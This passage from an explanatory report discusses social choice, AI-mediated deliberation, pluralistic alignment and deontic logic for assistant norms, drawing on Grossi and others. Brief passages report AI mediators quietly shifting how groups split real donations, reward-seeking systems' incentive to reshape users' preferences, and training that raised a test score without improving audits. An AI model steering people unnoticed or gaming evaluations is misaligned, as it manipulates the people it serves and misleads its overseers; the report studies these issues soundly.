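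Grossi concludes that organisers should "perhaps" prefer a simpler algorithm that does a job approximately to a deep-learning system that may do it better, unless legitimacy matters little, as in frequent decisions with low stakes. He accepts that language models could be extremely useful, for instance in translating between participants, but thinks that using them will always reduce legitimacy to some extent.

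Grossi also has doubts about filling in people's missing opinions. To draw its map of opinion, Polis replaces each missing reaction with the average reaction to that idea, and another platform, Remesh, uses predictions. If one of the three people who approve d had not yet reacted to b, Polis's method would give that person a score of 7/9 on b, close to full approval. Grossi says filling in opinions is arguably a democratic problem, because it attributes to people attitudes they never agreed to. Two years earlier, though, the white paper had called inferring preferences a possibly "viable solution" that needed ethical care.

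The argument about replication is weaker than it looks. If the organisers save the model, the prompt, the settings and the seeds, an outsider with the right hardware can in principle run the computation again. The number of parameters does not prevent this, since a computer does the work, as it would for a slate computed from thousands of votes. A company may keep its model secret or withdraw it, and small numerical differences between machines can change the text. But these obstacles matter much less for a model that anyone can download, so if replicating only means rerunning, the objection applies only to some language models.

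A successful rerun would show that the organisers had not tampered with the summary, but a participant would not learn from it why their idea was left out. With coverage, the organisers can answer that replacing d with this idea would bring in one person and leave three with nothing, and anyone with the votes can check that. A language model can also produce a reason, but that reason may not match the computation behind the summary. Grossi's concern therefore seems more convincing as a demand for explanation, although he states it as a demand for replication. The white paper recommends formal methods for a similar reason, which is that designers can use them to prove that a tool meets a standard of fairness before anyone uses it.

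Human mediators are a difficulty for both versions. When a chairperson sums up a meeting, nobody can rerun the reasoning behind the summary, and the chairperson's own account of it may be wrong. People accept the summary anyway, partly because they can object to it and vote it down. If the power to object and vote is enough for a human mediator, it might be enough for a machine.

### Experiments with AI mediators

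The best-known attempt to build such a machine is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. The team at Google DeepMind worked with 5,734 participants in small groups. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. A voting rule, the Schulze method, combined the predicted rankings. Participants then ranked the leading statements themselves and criticised the winner, and the machine revised it.

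Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's summary, *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. They also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Disagreement fell in groups that used the machine but not in groups that talked without a mediator. The same pattern appeared in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population.

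Grossi could easily accept one part of this machine, the Schulze count, because anyone can check it. But the rankings that go into the count are predictions of what people think, much like the missing opinions that he does not want platforms to fill in. In their follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) concede that the opacity of language models can undermine the legitimacy of the result. They suggest letting people see and correct the predictions. For a group of 1,000, they propose 100 tables of ten people. The machine would merge the tables' statements in two further stages, so that participants could inspect the statements at every stage. The original groups had at most five members, and the researchers warn that statements for very large groups could be short and bland.

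A newer experiment casts doubt on whether participants' approval is enough. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three divided a real donation budget of $7,200 among charities. In each round, they discussed the split by text for five minutes. Language models that led the discussion did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants still preferred having them. The main reason they gave was that the discussion felt more inclusive, although participation was no more equal.

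The comparison with the Habermas Machine is loose, since these were general-purpose models in very short chats, and the analysis of the shifts was exploratory. Even so, people were happy with a mediator that had moved their money, and they apparently didn't notice that it had. This supports Grossi's view that a platform needs some check besides user satisfaction.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) make the broader case for using AI in their position paper *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*. Citizens' assemblies need trained staff and typically have 50 to 200 members, whereas a language model can summarise, translate and moderate for each additional participant at little cost. They cite an experiment in which a model suggested politer wording to people arguing about politics. The suggestions improved the conversations without changing anyone's position on the issue. They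 partly disagree with Grossi about transparency, because a fully transparent system could still manipulate people.

But their view is closer to Grossi's than their title suggests. They prefer AI that finds agreement among positions people have written over AI that generates the agreement itself, as the Habermas Machine does. They also cite evidence that language models' summaries underrepresent minority views and change with the order of the contributions. A platform could test for underrepresentation with Grossi's coverage score, by counting how many participants approve of at least one view in the summary.

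Another objection is to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe, who argues that not even Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, thought deliberation should aim at consensus. A slate avoids this problem because it can include both a and d while their supporters continue to disagree.

### Slates and pluralistic alignment

AI developers face a similar choice when people disagree about how a model should answer. Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to reflect a range of human values instead of one averaged set. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers in a single response. A steerably pluralistic model answers from a particular perspective when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer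 about as often as a chosen population would.

Grossi writes about platforms for citizens, so any link between his work and combining human values in AI is an inference. Lindeboom and colleagues come close to drawing that link when they suggest that their results might help decide which questions to ask people who label data, a job that includes rating chatbot answers.

Suppose a, b and d are answers to a contested question and a chatbot can present only two of them. An Overton-pluralistic model then has the same task as the organiser who needs a slate of two, and coverage would select a and d. Harmonic scoring is closer to distributional pluralism. With ten places and enough ideas on both sides, it would give seven places to the group of seven and three to the group of three. The maximal lottery, one of the rules proposed for RLHF, would never choose d, because seven of the ten people prefer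 a.

Recent work brings slates closer to what chatbots do. According to *Habermolt* (2026), Fish and colleagues (2025) developed guarantees for slates that proportionally represent opinions people express in their own words, so participants no longer have to vote on a fixed list. *Habermolt* is closer to steerable pluralism. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and replying take more attention than most people can spare. Grossi's objection to attributing opinions to people would apply to this proposal too, unless people approved what their representatives said.

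A slate still differs from an Overton-pluralistic answer because coverage only counts supporters. The slate can include a false or abusive answer if someone in the sample approves only that answer, and it leaves out a reasonable answer that nobody in the sample holds. An Overton-pluralistic model should exclude the first and include the second, so somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable before a scoring rule can choose among them.

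## The view that AI should follow agreed norms instead of pooled preferences

Some researchers would start from norms, such as standards for which answers are reasonable, instead of votes. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, and that everyone affected should negotiate those standards. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a chatbot should behave as a good assistant would. Developers could still collect preferences as evidence of what people value, but should not make them the target of training.

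### Why preferences may be a poor stand-in for values

A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that we need the reason to predict what someone would want in a new situation. For example, a rater who prefers a short answer to a long one may value brevity or may have noticed a mistake in the long answer. In the second case, a model that learns to be brief has learned the wrong lesson.

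Some values are also hard to put on one scale. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without being indifferent between them. If the options were tied, slightly better pay in the second country would settle the choice, but it might not. A reward model gives every option a number, so it can only represent these two as ranked or tied.

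Preferences change too, and AI can change them. A system that earns reward by satisfying its users has an incentive to make them want things that are easier to provide. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that measuring preference satisfaction can't show whether a system respects people's choices or has shaped what they want.

Pooling preferences also creates a problem if people say what they would enjoy rather than what a model should do. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, even if they don't think it should. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a veto here. They also point out that raters in RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, so the method already trains models towards norms. If so, developers still need a way to combine raters' conflicting judgments about what is harmful.

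### The argument from Harsanyi's theorem

The strongest reply is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, that the AI's preferences do too, and that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Suppose also that the AI prefers x to y whenever everyone else does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs,

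U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

with weights that don't depend on x. An AI that follows norms must therefore violate one of these assumptions, unless its norms amount to a weighted sum of preferences.

Pooling preferences can fail to capture what a norm of fairness requires. Suppose two patients need the last dose of a drug, and each has a utility of 1 for getting it and 0 otherwise. If both patients' utilities have equal weight, giving the dose to the first patient and tossing a coin for it both have an expected total of 1, so an AI that maximizes this total must be indifferent between them, whereas a norm of fairness would require the coin toss.

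Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject several of the assumptions. They argue that a rational agent's preferences can have gaps, and that comparing people's utilities requires a moral argument that utility theory can't supply. They also think that no developer who could realistically build an impartial maximiser has an incentive to do so. These are good reasons to doubt that AI must maximise a weighted sum, but the assumption about unanimity is harder to give up. If everyone affected prefers x, it seems perverse for an AI to choose y because of a rule. For example, a privacy rule could stop an assistant from passing on someone's address even when that person wants it shared. An approach based on norms therefore needs a way to handle exceptions.

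Grossi has studied such questions formally, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not cite him. The closest link is that they cite a 2011 book on the logic of preference by Fenrong Liu, one of Grossi's co-authors. They suggest that deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, could help to produce training data for language models and to check their outputs. The idea of using Grossi's definitions for this purpose is this report's inference, as is everything below about how they apply to AI assistants.

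### Grossi's logic of norms

Grossi's slides *Some Themes in the Logic of Norms* start with a story by the legal philosopher Alf Ross about an invented tribe. Anyone who eats the chief's food becomes "tû-tû", and anyone who is tû-tû must undergo purification. The word only connects certain acts with a consequence, and Ross thought that legal terms such as "ownership" work in much the same way. "Private data" may be another, since it connects facts about a piece of information with a ban on revealing it.

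Rules of the form "X counts as Y in context c" make the first half of this connection. *The many faces of counts-as* (Grossi, Meyer and Dignum, 2008) distinguishes three readings of these rules. In the table, [c] means "in every situation within context c", [−c] means "in every situation outside context c", and [U] means "in every situation".

| Reading | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | [c](X → Y) | Within the context, every X is a Y |
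| Classification specific to the context | [c](X → Y) and ¬[U](X → Y) | This is true within the context but not everywhere |
| Constitutive rule | As above, with X → Y in a set of rules Γ such that [c]Γ and [−c]¬Γ | The rule is one of those that define the context |

The second half of the connection is obligation. The logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed defining "φ is obligatory" as □(¬φ → V), which means that a failure to do φ necessarily involves a violation, V. In *Norms as ascriptions of violations* (2011), Grossi combined this idea with counts-as rules, so that φ is obligatory when its absence counts as a violation. On the simplest reading of counts-as, this is [c](¬φ → V). Grossi's full definition also represents how fine the distinctions in a language are.

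A single V cannot distinguish bad violations from worse ones. In a standard puzzle, a legal code forbids murder but also requires any murderer to kill gently. If all murders are simply violations, the definition gives no reason to prefer a gentle one.

*Deontics = Betterness + Priority* (2010), which Grossi wrote with Johan van Benthem and Liu, solves this with a ranked list of properties φ₁, …, φₙ. The list starts with the most demanding property, and any situation that has one property also has all the later ones. For murder, the list is "no murder" and then "no murder, or a gentle one". It determines which situations are better and what people ought to do:

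- **Betterness:** s ⪯ s′ if and only if s′ has every property on the list that s has. Situation s′ is then at least as good as s.
- **Obligation:** O(φ | ψ) if and only if Max(ψ) ⊆ φ. Given ψ, φ ought to be the case if it is true in all the best situations where ψ is true.

Not murdering is best, but once a murder is certain, the best remaining situations are those where it is gentle. In *On the Two Faces of Deontics*, the longer version of the paper, van Benthem, Grossi and Liu prove that one can also find the obligations directly from the list, by skipping every property that ψ rules out and taking whatever the next property and ψ together imply.

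### An assistant with two priorities

Suppose an assistant must not reveal private data and, as a lower priority, must answer the question. Let r mean that it reveals private data and a that it answers. The list ¬r ∧ a, ¬r, ¬r ∨ a expresses these priorities and meets the condition that each property implies the next. The shorter list ¬r, a doesn't meet it, because a situation can have the first property without the second.

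| Outcome | ¬r ∧ a | ¬r | ¬r ∨ a | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and reveals nothing private | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| Does not answer and reveals nothing private | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| Answers and reveals private data | no | no | yes | 3 |
| Does not answer but reveals private data | no | no | no | 4 |

Normally the assistant ought to answer without revealing anything private. If every possible answer reveals private data, so that a → r, the top outcome is impossible. The best remaining outcome is the second, which gives O(¬a | a → r), so the assistant ought not to answer. If private data has already come out, only the bottom two outcomes remain, and the assistant ought to answer, written O(a | r). A developer who wants it to stop and report the leak instead must add that outcome to the list.

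Exceptions can enter the list in two ways. Suppose the assistant may reveal private data if the data's owner consents. The developer could replace the full ban on revealing private data with "reveal nothing private without consent", and the assistant would then answer whenever it had consent. Or the developer could keep the full ban and add the weaker one below it. Revealing data with consent would still be a violation, though a milder one, and the assistant would stay silent if it could. Van Benthem and colleagues favour the second method for killing in self-defence, because they think dropping the ban on killing is too drastic. When someone consents to sharing their address, the first method seems better, since it avoids overriding what everyone involved wants.

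### Whether a work email address is private data

Suppose a user asks how to contact a hospital's head of finance, and the only answer is a work email address. Let e mean that the assistant gives out a work email address. The hospital's public chatbot might have the rule [c](e → r), under which a work address counts as private data. Any answer would then reveal private data, so the chatbot ought not to answer. The staff directory might have the opposite rule, [d](e → ¬r), so its assistant ought to give the address. The two assistants have the same priorities and rank the four outcomes the same way.

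Without either rule, the list is little help. The best situations are those where the assistant gives the address and the address isn't private, so the logic requires an answer that reveals nothing private, but it doesn't determine whether this particular answer reveals anything private.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as private. Almost everyone could vote for "do not reveal private data" and still disagree about the hospital's chatbot. But some disagreements are about priorities. A person who considers the address private may still think a caller in an emergency should get it. The contexts in counts-as rules also fit the idea that different roles need different norms, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not use these rules.

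### The aggregation problem returns

The main objection to this approach is that people must still agree on the norms. Suppose a second group wants the assistant to put answering first, which swaps the second and third outcomes in the table. Van Benthem and colleagues, including Grossi, merge two sets of norms by keeping only the comparisons on which both agree. The merged ranking here keeps the top and bottom outcomes in place but leaves the middle two unranked relative to each other. If every answer reveals private data, the merged norms rule out revealing it without answering, but they don't determine whether the assistant should answer or stay silent. Van Benthem and colleagues leave open how to resolve such dilemmas, but they note, though not in the context of AI, that the question "seems to naturally bridge with the aggregation problem" in social choice theory.

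Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that each group can have its own AI system when the system hardly affects outsiders. When people haven't agreed on norms, they say, developers can use the norms that people would accept if they bargained. They also argue that people should find it easier to agree on some norms than on a single scale for ranking every possible consequence. This is plausible for general norms, but the email example suggests that some of the disagreement only moves to their interpretation. Hypothetical bargains also require predicting what people would accept, and Grossi has doubts about attributing opinions to people in this way. Halpern and colleagues describe alignment as a search for fair principles for including people's diverse values, which makes the choice of norms part of social choice.

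A 2023 experiment showed that choosing norms can itself involve a voting rule. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on the online platform Polis. The organisers removed duplicates, turned statements with broad support into a constitution, and trained a model on it. About half of the ideas in this constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's version and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

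Polis had found two groups with different opinions, and the organisers looked for statements that both supported. Their measure, group-aware consensus, roughly multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. If one group has 800 members and the other 200, a statement accepted by 90% of the first and 30% of the second has 78% support overall but scores only 0.27. A statement accepted by 60% of each group scores 0.36. This protects the smaller group, but using the measure is still a choice of voting rule, just as in RLHF. The constitution left out a statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because neither had enough support across the groups. The model therefore had no agreed norm for the conflict that divided the groups.

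In 2024 Anthropic added a principle from this experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, and revised parts of its Model Spec, the document that describes the behaviour it wants. In both cases the company decided which of the public's advice to adopt.

### Principles as voters

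Conitzer and colleagues suggest another way to combine voting and norms, in which principles act as the voters. Raters would justify their rankings by scoring each answer on a fixed list of principles. The AI system would learn to rate answers by each principle separately, then learn how to combine those ratings. People could choose the principles beforehand by an ordinary vote.

This changes what the impossibility theorems mean. Arrow's theorem is alarming because nobody wants one citizen to dictate every collective decision. But people may well want privacy to prevail over helpfulness every time, as it does in the assistant's priority list, where helpfulness decides only between outcomes that are equally good for privacy. Dictatorship by a principle can be acceptable because a principle, unlike a citizen, has no claim to equal treatment. The drawback is that even a trivial breach of privacy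 then outweighs any benefit of answering. Weighting the principles would avoid this, but the people who chose the weights would face the original aggregation problem.

### Whether written norms govern a trained model

In Grossi's logic, obligations are defined in terms of the list, so changing the list changes them immediately. A constitution affects a language model less directly. In the original method, as Conitzer and colleagues describe it, a model repeatedly draws a principle from the constitution and revises an answer to fit it. Developers then train the model on the revised answers and on another model's judgments of which of two answers fits the principles better. Drawing principles one at a time gives none of them priority. Even if the constitution ranked privacy above helpfulness, the trained model would follow that ranking only as far as it had learned it from examples.

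Recent evidence on how well such learning carries over to new situations is mixed. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues reported in *Teaching Claude Why* that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which by then explained how Claude should act and why. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

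The last result fits the claim that a list of approved choices teaches too little without the reasons for them. This support is indirect because the researchers compared kinds of alignment training, not norms with preferences. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies models' internal workings, was less optimistic. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

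An assistant might therefore protect email addresses in a chat and still copy them into a public file when it works as an agent. A formal list of norms could help developers find such inconsistencies, though it can't prevent them. Developers could derive the required behaviour for many combinations of facts and contexts, then test whether the model complies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose this kind of check as a use for deontic logic in general. The test would still need agreed counts-as rules, because without them nobody could score the answer about the head of finance.
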